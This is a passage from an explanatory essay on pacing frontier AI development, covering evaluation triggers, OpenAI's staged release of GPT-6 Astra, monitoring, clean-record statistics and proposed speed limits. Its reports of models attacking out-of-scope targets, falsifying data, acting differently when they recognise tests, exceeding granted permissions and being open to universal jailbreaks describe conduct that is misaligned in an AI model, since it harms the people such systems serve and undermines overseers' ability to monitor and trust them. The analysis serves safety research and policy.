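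OpenAI began with the shortest interval between checks. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's 2023 promise to evaluate frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same figure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also committed the company to forecasting risks so that it could start work on safeguards early.

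The corresponding clause of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as METR quotes it, omits the figure. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that substantially extend what its systems can do (even if only staff use them), significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, and minor updates that turn out unexpectedly strong. If forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm before release, OpenAI picks a suitable point during development to test it. The new clause covers improvements that measuring computation alone would miss, but it leaves the timing of tests during training to the company's judgement.

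The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to add continuous monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI said that automated systems now monitor its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and if staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. It could greatly shorten the lag in detecting harmful behaviour, but it does not measure ability, so a model could pass a capability threshold without triggering an alert.

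OpenAI's capability tests can also produce quick decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Astra over "the past few days". The night before publishing, the company concluded from these tests that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. This lag of days is much shorter than the 60 days in the example, but it excludes any time Astra had the ability before the tests, which depends on the interval between checks.

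Google DeepMind made a similar change. Under its 2024 framework, it aimed to check models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. By version 3.0, it assessed a new frontier model before first releasing it externally, and assessed later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. But somebody has to measure the increase to know that an assessment is due. According to METR, Google DeepMind does this partly with automated benchmarks, which it may run when it finishes a stage of training.

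Automated tests of this kind could restore a fixed interval without the rush that Anthropic complained about. A company could run them every week and start a thorough assessment when the scores rise by a set amount, or after a set number of months at the latest. In the formula, the weekly tests would determine the interval and the thorough assessment would determine the lag.

### Rules that tighten near the limit

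With a trigger, a company either proceeds at full speed or stops. Fisheries managers, who also work from late and noisy estimates, often make more gradual adjustments with a harvest control rule, a formula set in advance that turns the latest estimate of a fish stock into the next permitted catch. Under the "40-10" rule for groundfish off the US Pacific coast, the permitted catch starts to shrink when the stock falls below 40 percent of its unfished level and reaches zero at 10 percent. At 25 percent, the permitted catch is half what it is at 40 percent.

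Anthropic's 2024 option of allowing less than a fourfold increase near a threshold was a step in this direction, though it left the amount to one officer's discretion. A company could fix the amount beforehand. For example, a hypothetical rule might let a model use up half of the doublings left before the threshold between one check and the next. With a threshold of 160 hours, a model at 40 hours has two doublings left and may grow to 80. After that it may grow to 113 hours, then to 135. The company would check the model after each step, before it got closer to the threshold. Fixing the amount would also give an officer under pressure to finish a training run less room to make an exception.

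### Testing the rule before relying on it

Fisheries scientists also test a harvest control rule before managers adopt it, using a method called management strategy evaluation. They simulate a fish population whose true size they know and generate survey data from it with realistic errors. They then apply the rule to those data alone, remove the resulting catch from the simulated population, and repeat the process over simulated decades. They run the simulation many times to measure how often the stock collapses and how much fish the boats catch. They also run simulations that violate some of the rule's assumptions, to see whether it still works.

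The International Whaling Commission's scientists developed a whaling rule this way, using simulations that covered a century. The simulations included cases where surveys overcounted whales or whalers had under-reported past catches. Under the rule, once the last survey is more than eight years old, the permitted catch shrinks until there is a new one. The commission accepted the rule in 1994 but has never used it to set commercial catches, because its ban on commercial whaling is still in force.

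This section's example allows a small version of such a test. The table gives the model's true time horizon, in hours, when the company can first act in the worst case. The threshold is 160 hours and the lag is 60 days throughout.

| What is actually true | Trigger 72, checks every 90 days | Trigger 50, checks every 90 days | Trigger 50, checks every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 196 days | 123 | 85 | 68 |
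| Doubling in 131 days | 160 | 110 | 80 |
| Doubling in 89 days | 233 | 160 | 100 |
| Doubling in 69 days | 326 | 224 | 123 |
| Doubling in 131 days, but tests show only two thirds of true ability | 240 | 165 | 120 |
| Doubling in 131 days, plus one jump that doubles ability | 320 | 220 | 160 |

The 72-hour trigger is exactly right if its assumptions hold, but it fails in four of the six cases. The 50-hour trigger with quarterly checks fails in three, one of them narrowly. Only the rule in the last column stays within the threshold in every case, but if growth is steady at 131 days per doubling, it would make the company act about 131 days earlier than necessary. A full evaluation would run thousands of cases with random errors and report how often the rule failed and how much delay it caused. It would also let the company's decisions affect the simulated model's growth, which Bova's simulations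 of underfunded testing did not do.

The whaling scientists' treatment of old data would be easy to copy. The amount of further scaling a company is allowed could shrink automatically once its last thorough assessment passed a certain age. A company that missed its deadline would then lose some of its allowance, and extending the interval between assessments would no longer be the convenient response to a missed deadline.

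Other parts of the method carry over less well to AI. Fisheries scientists can often base their simulations on decades of catch data and knowledge of how fish breed. Nobody has comparable data on how AI capability grows once AI does much of the research, and a simulation can test a rule only against surprises that somebody thought to include. Some models also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, which fish don't do in a survey. When managers close a fishery in time, the stock usually grows back, so they can correct a mistake by cutting later catches. By contrast, pausing scaling doesn't remove abilities that models already have, so a developer that crosses a threshold by mistake has to restrict or withdraw the model, and even that may not be enough if somebody has already copied it.

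## Widening access in stages

A staged release limits how many people and systems a model reaches before more evidence comes in, because the developer can't count on recalling the model once people have it. The model goes first to the developer's own staff, then to selected outsiders, then to the public with some features held back, and later it gains more tools and permissions. Each step needs a condition for taking it and a way to reverse it if later evidence is bad. The size of the steps and the time between them set the deployment rate.

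### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI had strong reason to release GPT-6 Astra carefully in September 2026, because it was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's safeguards had to cover both people misusing Astra and Astra exceeding its instructions when nobody meant any harm.

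The steps below come from that post, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the safety tests, and from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Step | Who got what | Condition | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted internal use | Staff, under tight controls | Astra passes alignment tests; a monitor covers all tool use | The monitor alerts people who can stop the work |
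| Wider internal use | Staff, with Astra as a coding agent | The restricted period is over | The same |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations | Leadership judges the safeguards sufficient | The monitor pauses or ends tasks; OpenAI restricts or bans accounts |
| "Over the coming days" | Paying users, developers and cloud customers | None stated beyond the launch decision | The same |
| Advanced hacking work | A small group of testers, then vetted defenders | Users prove who they are and secure their accounts | OpenAI withdraws the advanced features |
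| 29 September | "Dots", always-on agents with their own computer, browser and connected apps | Further tests; leadership judges the safeguards sufficient | The monitor pauses or ends tasks |

OpenAI limited what Astra would do as well as who could use it. The public version helps to review code and fix flaws, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for such exploits under the standard safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own defences, the figures were 7 and 77 percent. The same model was therefore at different stages of release for different users.

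The published conditions mostly specify a kind of evidence but not how much is enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The internal report behind that decision may contain firm limits, since OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers. But outsiders can't see any such limits, so they can't check whether Astra met them or whether they changed.

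The plan also left little time between giving the first organisations access and opening the model to the paying public. OpenAI's newer monitoring should catch some harm within hours, but harm that it misses could take weeks to surface, as the Medicare break-in did. OpenAI could therefore learn from the first group mainly how well the safeguards ran and how often they interrupted legitimate work. Even this short delay frustrated users, and Altman apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

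OpenAI's methods for pulling back access work best for single tasks and accounts. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can end a task or pause it until the user has reviewed it. Because the monitor runs while the model works, OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause developer requests that carry nothing linking them into one conversation. For suspicious accounts, OpenAI can add monitoring, make Astra refuse more, remove advanced features or ban the user. Its launch documents do not name a result that would make it reverse a whole step in widening access, such as by limiting Astra to the first organisations again.

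### What outside testers could not establish

Several outside groups tested Astra before release and raised specific doubts. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation. It also ran out of time to test whether Astra can evade monitoring while working as an agent, and made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

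Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, did so in 36 of 100. Astra may have falsified data less often partly because it recognised the exercise as a test. Across Apollo's tests, it mentioned being tested in about half of samples at the highest setting. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

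The security firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts saw one, after they gave Astra a browser's source code, up to 64 helper agents and a total of 41 hours. One test without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence about a longer or better-equipped attempt.

### What a clean record proves

Once a model is in use, the developer can count runs as well as tests. Suppose each run independently has the same small chance p of causing a serious incident. The chance of n runs without one is

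chance of a clean record = (1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no events in n trials would be less than 5 percent.

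In a hypothetical case, a company sees no serious incidents in 100,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the incident rate at 3 in 100,000. The company plans 10 million more runs. Even at that low rate, it should expect 300 incidents. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the company can't rule out 300 incidents from this record.

The rule also shows how much the clean results in OpenAI's system card can support.

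| Result | Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Astra drew no flag of the highest severity in simulated coding tasks | 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 |
| No malicious email succeeded when an attacking model kept refining it against dots | 2,638 | 1 in 880 |
| Dots never misbehaved when given misleading hints | 151 | 1 in 50 |
| Dots coped every time permissions explicitly changed during a task | 17 | 1 in 6 |

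All four results are clean, but the last is compatible with one failure in every six attempts. The first is much stronger evidence, yet it is still compatible with about 550 of the most serious incidents in 10 million tasks. Astra also drew 34 flags at the second-highest severity, for actions such as using a service's secret key without permission. At that rate, 10 million tasks would produce about 6,300 such flags.

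The simulation's flag count also did not distinguish between two models with very different histories. GPT-5.6 Sol, like the other model, drew no flags at the highest severity, although Fortune (2026) reports that it was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The simulation replayed coding requests from OpenAI's staff, while the attack happened during a hacking test, so a clean record on one kind of work was weak evidence of how a model would behave on the other. In September OpenAI amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

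The count also depends on the share of incidents the monitor catches. If it catches only half of all serious incidents, the chance that a run produces a *detected* incident is half of p, and the bound on p doubles to 6/n. For the constructed company, 300 possible incidents become 600. A company can estimate the share its monitor catches by planting known examples, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

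### Correcting for late reports

A run counts as clean only when any harm from it has had time to surface. Growing use makes this a serious problem, because most runs are then recent. If total use doubles every D months and harm takes L months to surface, the share of runs old enough to count is

share observed long enough = 1 / 2^(L / D)

If the hypothetical company's total use doubles monthly and harm takes two months to surface, only 25,000 of its 100,000 runs are old enough for any harm to have surfaced. The upper bound on the incident rate then rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 25,000, and the number of incidents it allows in the next 10 million runs rises from 300 to 1,200.

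Faster growth adds runs but reduces the share observed for long enough to count. A company whose use doubled every two weeks would still report 100,000 clean runs, but only a sixteenth of them would count, and the bound would allow 4,800 incidents.

### When copies fail together

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but copies of one model are far from independent. Suppose the 100,000 runs come from 1,000 customers who each repeat the same task 100 times. If the model handles a task the same way every time, the company has observed only 1,000 trials. The bound is then 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 incidents in 10 million runs. The refined emails in OpenAI's test raise a similar problem, because the 2,638 attempts came from 100 chains in which each email built on the last. Counting only the chains as independent would raise the bound from 1 in 880 to about 1 in 33.

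A flaw that nothing has triggered yet is worse. Every copy of a model might fail in the same rare condition, such as when a prompt contains a phrase that disables its refusals. Millions of runs can be clean until somebody finds the phrase, and then thousands can fail in a day. The company has in effect a single trial of whether the flaw exists, because all the copies come from the same training.

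The people at one stage may also differ from those at the next. Vetted defenders can show that a safeguard blocks too much of their work, or that the model sometimes exceeds its instructions, but not what criminals would do with the model. A company has to rely on hired attackers to learn that until the public has access.

New permissions change the tasks a model takes on. Dots run on Astra, but each can also work for long periods, pass work to other agents and follow up by email. OpenAI tested them on chains of tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without notice. It flagged 8.6 percent of samples with seven tasks in a chain and 19.7 percent with twelve. If each task had carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve would have been about 14 percent. The difference could be noise, or longer chains could make each task riskier. OpenAI rated the violations as moderate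 and found no severe breach, but a record built on short tasks would have underestimated the rate. The safest practice is to start a new count for each important permission and include only runs in which the model could use it.

### How far exposure may grow at each step

These bounds lead to a limit on growth. A developer first decides how many serious incidents, B, it could accept before it learns of any of them. Suppose N runs are old enough for harm to have surfaced, none has shown any, and total exposure grows by a factor of g during one monitoring lag.

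There are then (g − 1) × N newer runs whose harm might still be hidden. The rate is at most about 3/N, so those runs could hide 3 × (g − 1) incidents on average. Keeping that number at or below B requires

g ≤ 1 + B / 3

N cancels out because a longer record lowers the bound on the rate but also means more new runs for the same g. The company whose use doubled monthly had a g of 4 over its two-month lag, so nine serious incidents could already have happened without its knowledge. The table shows how long exposure would take to grow tenfold if a developer kept to the limit. Lags of two months and one week roughly match how long OpenAI took to notice the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins.

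| Incidents accepted (B) | Growth allowed per lag | Tenfold growth, two-month lag | Tenfold growth, one-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 times | 3.3 months | 12 days |
| 3 | 2 times | 6.6 months | 23 days |
| 1 | 1.33 times | 16 months | 8 weeks |
| 0.01 | 1.003 times | 115 years | 13 years |

A company that can accept three incidents may double its exposure in each lag. If it shortens the lag, the same tolerance permits tenfold growth in about three weeks instead of more than six months. The last row describes harm so severe that the company would accept only a 1 percent chance of it. At that tolerance, a clean record of any length justifies almost no growth, so the case for expansion has to rest on other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm or that a barrier would stop it.

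The limit can't set the size of the first group, because there is no record of runs yet. Internal use and testing have to supply a cautious estimate of the incident rate. If that estimate is 1 in 1,000, a first group that makes 1,000 runs would have one incident on average. After one incident, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so a company that accepts three incidents may grow by a factor of 1.6 per lag instead of 2. If the company fixes the fault by retraining the model, it should be wary of counting the old model's runs at all.

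The formula has the same weaknesses as the rule of three. It assumes independent runs, a steady rate and a known lag, so a careful developer would treat the result as an upper limit and grow more slowly when users or tasks are changing.

### The case for wide early release

Supporters of early release argue that real use reveals faults that testing misses, and simple arithmetic supports this for rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million runs, a simulation of 54,218 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of showing it, while 10 million real runs would show it about ten times. Real use also avoids some of the doubt that arises when a model recognizes a test. OpenAI built simulated tasks from original work by several models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent for those models in the original work.

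Astra's release offers some support for this. OpenAI says that using the model internally shaped the safeguards for outside customers, including the monitor. Defenders who wait for a model also lose time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which the company reported to the software's maintainers.

But it matters how wide the release has to be. Suppose, as before, that a fault causes harm once in a million runs and the harm takes two months to surface. At 1 million runs a month, the first incident happens after about a month on average, and the company learns of it after three months, when there have been about three incidents. At 10 million runs a month, the company learns of the first incident after about 2.1 months, when there have been about 21. The tenfold increase in use brings the warning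 less than a month sooner and adds about 18 incidents.

The balance changes for much rarer faults. A fault that appears once in 100 million runs would take more than eight years to cause its first incident in the smaller release, and ten months in the larger one. Wide release is therefore most informative about very rare faults, which makes it attractive when each failure does little damage and a developer can repair it. For example, when a filter wrongly blocks a request, the user complains at once and the company adjusts the filter.

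### Harm that nobody can reverse

The case against early release is strongest for harm that a developer can't repair after learning of it. A company can't make stolen medical records private again the way it can replace a stolen password. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions. Even one such incident would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn about the risk.

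OpenAI released Astra's ordinary skills widely, where mistakes are mostly reversible, and held back the hacking skills that could lead to those scenarios. This is better than giving everyone the full model a little later, because the company can learn from wide use without making the most dangerous ability widely available.

The separation depends on refusals and filters, though, because public users and vetted defenders use the same model. Without the filters, Astra refused 91.5 percent of adversarial hacking requests that OpenAI had designed to get past earlier models. Four outside firms attacked the model with its filters on and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI still expects that any model of this kind has some universal bypasses, which work across many forbidden requests. If somebody published one for Astra, every paying user could gain the withheld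 skills that day, without OpenAI deciding to widen access. The company could block the method or shut off access once it noticed, but people would keep any exploits they had already written.

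## Speed limits and waiting periods

Small steps are the natural precaution against irreversible harm, because evidence can arrive before the next step makes the harm larger. But a company that chooses its own steps may prefer a big one, since it keeps much of the profit while other people bear much of the harm. A speed limit deals with this by capping how far the company may go in each period. Two economists have worked out when such a cap works better than other rules. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had adopted a mild restriction of a similar kind and was asking for a stricter one to be made law.

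### One step at a time

A constructed example with two periods shows how a cap can help. A technology can run at level 0, 1 or 2. With probability 0.7 it is good, and each unit of level gives society a benefit of 1 per period. Otherwise it is bad, and each unit does society 3 of harm per period. One period of use at level 1 reveals which it is, but nobody can lower the level once it has been raised. The firm that runs the technology gets the full benefit but bears only a third of the harm, so it loses 1 per period for each unit if the technology is bad.

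| Path | Society's expected payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at level 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight to level 2 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Start at level 1, then go to level 2 only if the technology is good | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Before anyone knows whether the technology is good or bad, a unit of use is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2 to society per period. Starting at level 2 means two units of use for two periods, which yields −0.8. Starting at level 1 yields −0.2 in the first period. In the second, society gets 2 if the technology is good, because use rises to level 2, and −3 if it is bad, because the firm is stuck at level 1. The second period therefore averages 0.5, and the total is 0.3.

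Without a cap, the firm jumps straight to level 2, because it expects a payoff of 1.6 instead of 1.5. A cap at level 1 in the first period, rising to 2 only after good news, lowers the firm's expected payoff by 0.1 and improves society's by 1.1. Most of that improvement comes from irreversibility. If the firm could shut the technology down after bad news, society would get 1.0 from the jump and 1.2 from the single step, so the cap would improve society's payoff by only 0.2.

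The right cap also depends on the chance that the technology is good. Moving one step at a time is best for society only if that chance is between two thirds and six sevenths, or about 67 and 86 percent. Below that range society should stay at level 0, and above it the firm may as well jump. Two people who agree on everything else in the example could therefore want opposite policies, with one wanting a ban because they put the chance at 60 percent and the other wanting no limit because they put it at 90.

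### Why a cap can beat a charge

A regulator could instead charge the firm for jumping. A charge of 0.2 would stop the firm in the example, which gains only 0.1 from the jump. But a firm that bore a tenth of the harm would gain 0.52, so it would pay the charge and jump. The cap stops both firms, and the regulator doesn't have to know how much of the harm each one ignores.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a much more general version of this. In their model, a technology can have many levels over many periods. Evidence can come from scaling up, from the passage of time, or only from both together, as when a side effect appears after enough use and enough years. The regulator may tax, subsidise or forbid any path. To set an adaptive speed limit, it works out the path it would choose, given only its own evidence, if it ran the technology itself. It then forbids the firm to go above that path, which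 changes as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing if it stays below the path.

They prove in their first theorem that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned in private or how much of the harm the firm ignores, so a rule's worst case is the possible firm for which it works out worst for society.

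The proof starts with a firm that knows exactly what the regulator knows. No rule can get more out of that firm than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, which in the example is 0.3. It remains to show that every other firm does at least as well under the cap. Such a firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. If v is society's payoff, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g(0) = 0 and the slope of g never falls as v rises. The firm therefore gives relatively more weight to success, and less to harm, than society does. From this Koh and Sanguanmoo derive that

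society's gain from going slower ≥ firm's gain from going slower / g′(0)

where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero. Whenever the firm finds it worthwhile to slow down, society benefits too. In the example g′(0) is 1. A firm that privately knows the technology is bad saves itself 2 by staying at level 0, and it saves society 6.

A cap that does well in the worst case can still do poorly on average. Suppose the firm knows before it starts whether the technology is good or bad. Without a cap, it would jump in if the technology were good and stay out if it were bad, which is worth 2.8 to society on average. The cap would delay the good technology and reduce this to 2.1. A regulator who thought it more than 61 percent likely that the firm already knew would do better, on average, without the cap. The case for a speed limit on AI is strong only if companies know little about their own models'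 dangers, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that this is often true.

### Why the regulator would keep to it

Announced rules often fail because the people who made them later want to change them. The second theorem is that, among rules with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit avoids this problem. The regulator never reaches a point where another rule would be better for society regardless of what the firm knows or wants, so it doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance.

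Koh and Sanguanmoo identify three ways other rules can break down. The firm may stop or carry on purely to influence what the regulator does next. The regulator may learn enough to rule out a danger that had justified part of the rule. Or the regulator may lose its reason to enforce the rule once the technology reaches a higher level.

Suppose the regulator keeps the cap but also pays the firm a subsidy of 3 for using its full allowance. A firm that knew the technology was bad would still use it for two periods, because it would lose 2 and collect 3. If every firm knew the truth, society would get 0.3 on average, compared with 2.1 under the cap alone. The subsidy preserves the guarantee but removes the benefit of the firm's private knowledge, so the regulator would want to cancel it. In the general proof, any payment that draws the firm up towards the limit can similarly be replaced with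 a flat one, which leaves society at least as well off in every case and better off in some.

Under the plain cap, the regulator has nothing to cancel. The cap already allows level 2 after good news and forbids any further increase after bad news, which is what the regulator wants in each case.

### What the theorems take for granted

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI only in part.

| Assumption | How AI may differ |
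|---|---|
| There is one firm | Several companies compete, some of them beyond the regulator's reach |
| The technology is either good or bad | A model can help most users and be dangerous in a few hands |
| Levels never fall | Developers can withdraw access, but not stolen copies |
| The firm knows at least as much as the regulator | A regulator may hold intelligence or reports from rival companies |
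| Both start from the same odds | Experts disagree widely about the danger |
| The firm is at least as willing to take risks as society | This is probably true of most companies |
| The regulator can observe the level, enforce the cap and act for society | Capability is hard to measure, and officials have interests of their own |

The second theorem also requires a finite number of levels, which matters little in practice. The model's most important limitation is that it leaves out rivals, so a firm that slows down loses only time. A real company that slows down may lose its place to a less careful competitor.

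The results still hold if a bad technology can turn good while people look for remedies, as long as remedies are no easier to find at larger scale. Waiting then gives safety researchers time to fix the danger as well as discover it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Speed limits that companies set for themselves

A company could write a speed limit into its safety policy. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that each company work out how fast it could improve its models while its current safety processes still worked, and commit not to go faster. Those processes can break down at higher speeds because tests may need repeating more often, outside overseers may not keep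 up with decisions, and employees may have too little time to report that the company is breaking its policy. A public limit would also reassure rivals that they need not rush.

Forethought gives no number for the speed limit, but it does give one for the danger that would make a limit necessary. It considers AI very dangerous once AI could triple the pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023. A company that used to halve the computation needed for a given result every 12 months would then halve it every four, an eightfold gain in a year from software alone. The warning sign is a doubled pace, plausibly because of AI, sustained for three years' worth of progress in 18 months. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough. A company that sees this sign should pause unless it has strong protective measures, and it should measure its progress every two months.

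The 18-month window delays the warning. If the pace suddenly tripled, nine months would pass before the previous 18 contained three years' worth of progress. The six-month version would take three months. Forethought recognises that the first sign fails when AI speeds up suddenly, so it adds a second, based on how many AI research tasks a model can do unaided. It suggests, for example, that a model that can't do five out of ten such tasks is unlikely to speed up progress much.

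METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace has doubled, which matches Forethought's warning level. The top of METR's range matches the danger level. The comparison is rough because METR measured from a later period. Still, a company following Forethought's advice would now have to show either that the sign had not appeared or that its protections were good enough.

A limit that a company sets for itself lacks the main advantage of the cap in the second theorem, which is that the regulator wants to keep the cap because it wants what society wants. The firm in the example would gain 0.1 by breaking the cap. Forethought also allows a company to exceed its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", or to adopt a new policy with a higher limit. The first exception is narrower than a general appeal to competition, because the company has to show that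 a particular rival is less careful. The second has no such condition, so a company could raise the limit each time it became inconvenient. Forethought ranks speed limits below security, safeguards against misaligned AI and external oversight.

### A wait before a model helps to build the next

Amodei's November plan would put the limit in law, alongside risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the power to block dangerous models. Companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, so he wants the law to draw a line between that and full recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend this substantially. He compares the waiting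 period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, along with a delay to training its next model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on more capable successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. The wait starts when training ends, so the rule also covers models the company never releases.

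Safety work is exempt from Anthropic's wait, and the law would probably have narrow exceptions for it too. The exemption makes sense because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. But work that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful, so somebody has to decide which projects count as safety work. A model with a hidden flaw could also help build the tests meant to find it.

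A waiting period is looser than an adaptive speed limit because it delays one use of a model without limiting how capable the model may be or how many copies may run. A model that falls just short of "significantly greater capabilities" would escape the wait, so a company might split a large gain into several small ones unless the law compared each model with a fixed reference.

### How much time a wait buys

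Häggström finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to pass beyond human control and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits would then delay that point by 84 days, less than three months. He considers this estimate generous because six generations may be too many and work would probably continue during the waits.

The real delay is probably shorter, because people and older models keep working. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, then

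delay per generation = wait × (1 − 1 / r)

This holds as long as the wait ends before the next generation is ready. The table applies it to three waits, with Häggström's assumption in the last column.

| Wait | Research 1.5 times as fast | Research 3 times as fast | No work during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 9 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

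If a model made research 50 percent faster, six 14-day waits would add 28 days in total, and six 90-day waits would add 180. If a generation normally took 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by about 4 percent and a 90-day wait by 25 percent. Under the formula, a wait causes little delay while AI contributes little to research and more delay as AI does more of it, which counts in the proposal's favour.

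A waiting period also limits how fast models can build their successors. If each new model must be held for 14 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six generations and a 90-day wait four, while the nine-month lag on research models that the AI Futures Project proposes would allow little more than one. If each generation doubled capability, a 14-day wait would permit a doubling every two weeks, while a 90-day wait would limit the pace to about the fastest rate METR has measured, one doubling every 89 days.

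The longer wait, 60 days, would already interfere with current schedules. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its most powerful models to date 48 days later, on 9 November. If both releases had counted as significantly more capable, a 60-day wait could have kept Opus 5.5 out of capabilities research until after the November models appeared, although release dates are not training dates.

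Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic supports much of this, since even the 90-day limit allows growth 50% faster than METR's rate since 2023, and more if a single generation does better than double. The longer wait could prevent successive generations from each arriving in a fraction of the time the last one took, but anyone who thinks today's pace is already too dangerous needs a different rule.

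Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait on its own. He holds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei doesn't accept that Anthropic is on such a track. He believes careful developers can make the risk very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. They disagree mostly about the odds of disaster, and in the two-period example people's estimates of those odds determine whether they would stop or take one step.

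In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) is also unconvinced. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread as rivals compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" and notes that the company, by racing to stay ahead, pushes others to race towards superintelligence too. Even if the whole industry copied a 14-day wait, it would change little.

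### When tests take longer than the wait

A wait is useful only if people learn or fix something before it ends. Fourteen days would have been long enough for Apollo's three days of tests on Astra, but not for the month Anthropic once wanted for testing and deciding. Sixty days would have covered that month and also the 54 days OpenAI took to record the Medicare break-in. Only the 90-day wait would have been long enough for METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. None of the three waits would have covered the roughly seven months OpenAI apparently took to discover its file upload.

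Extending the two-period example to three periods shows the effect of late evidence. Suppose use in the first period doesn't reveal the truth until just before the third. Society gets 0.1 if it stays at level 1 until the evidence arrives, and −1.0 if it moves to level 2 on schedule in the second period. It would have got 0.8 if the evidence had arrived promptly. A delay that ends on a fixed date can therefore be worse than never starting use, if it lets the level rise before the question is settled.

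One solution is to end the wait on a fixed day or when the tests are complete, whichever is later. Evaluators could start on unfinished versions of the model, as Anthropic's first policy required, so that less work remains after training. Because slow testing would prolong the wait, the company would have a reason to give evaluators more computation and better access. But the rule would also put pressure on evaluators to finish early, so the law should state which tests are required and let the evaluators decide when those tests are complete.

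Amodei's version relies on the agency's power to extend the wait. That power makes the speed limit adaptive, but it puts the burden on officials to act before the waiting period ends. If an agency lacked the staff or nerve to do so, companies would begin using untested models in capabilities research on day 61 or 91. Extending the wait automatically until the tests are finished would put the burden on the company instead.

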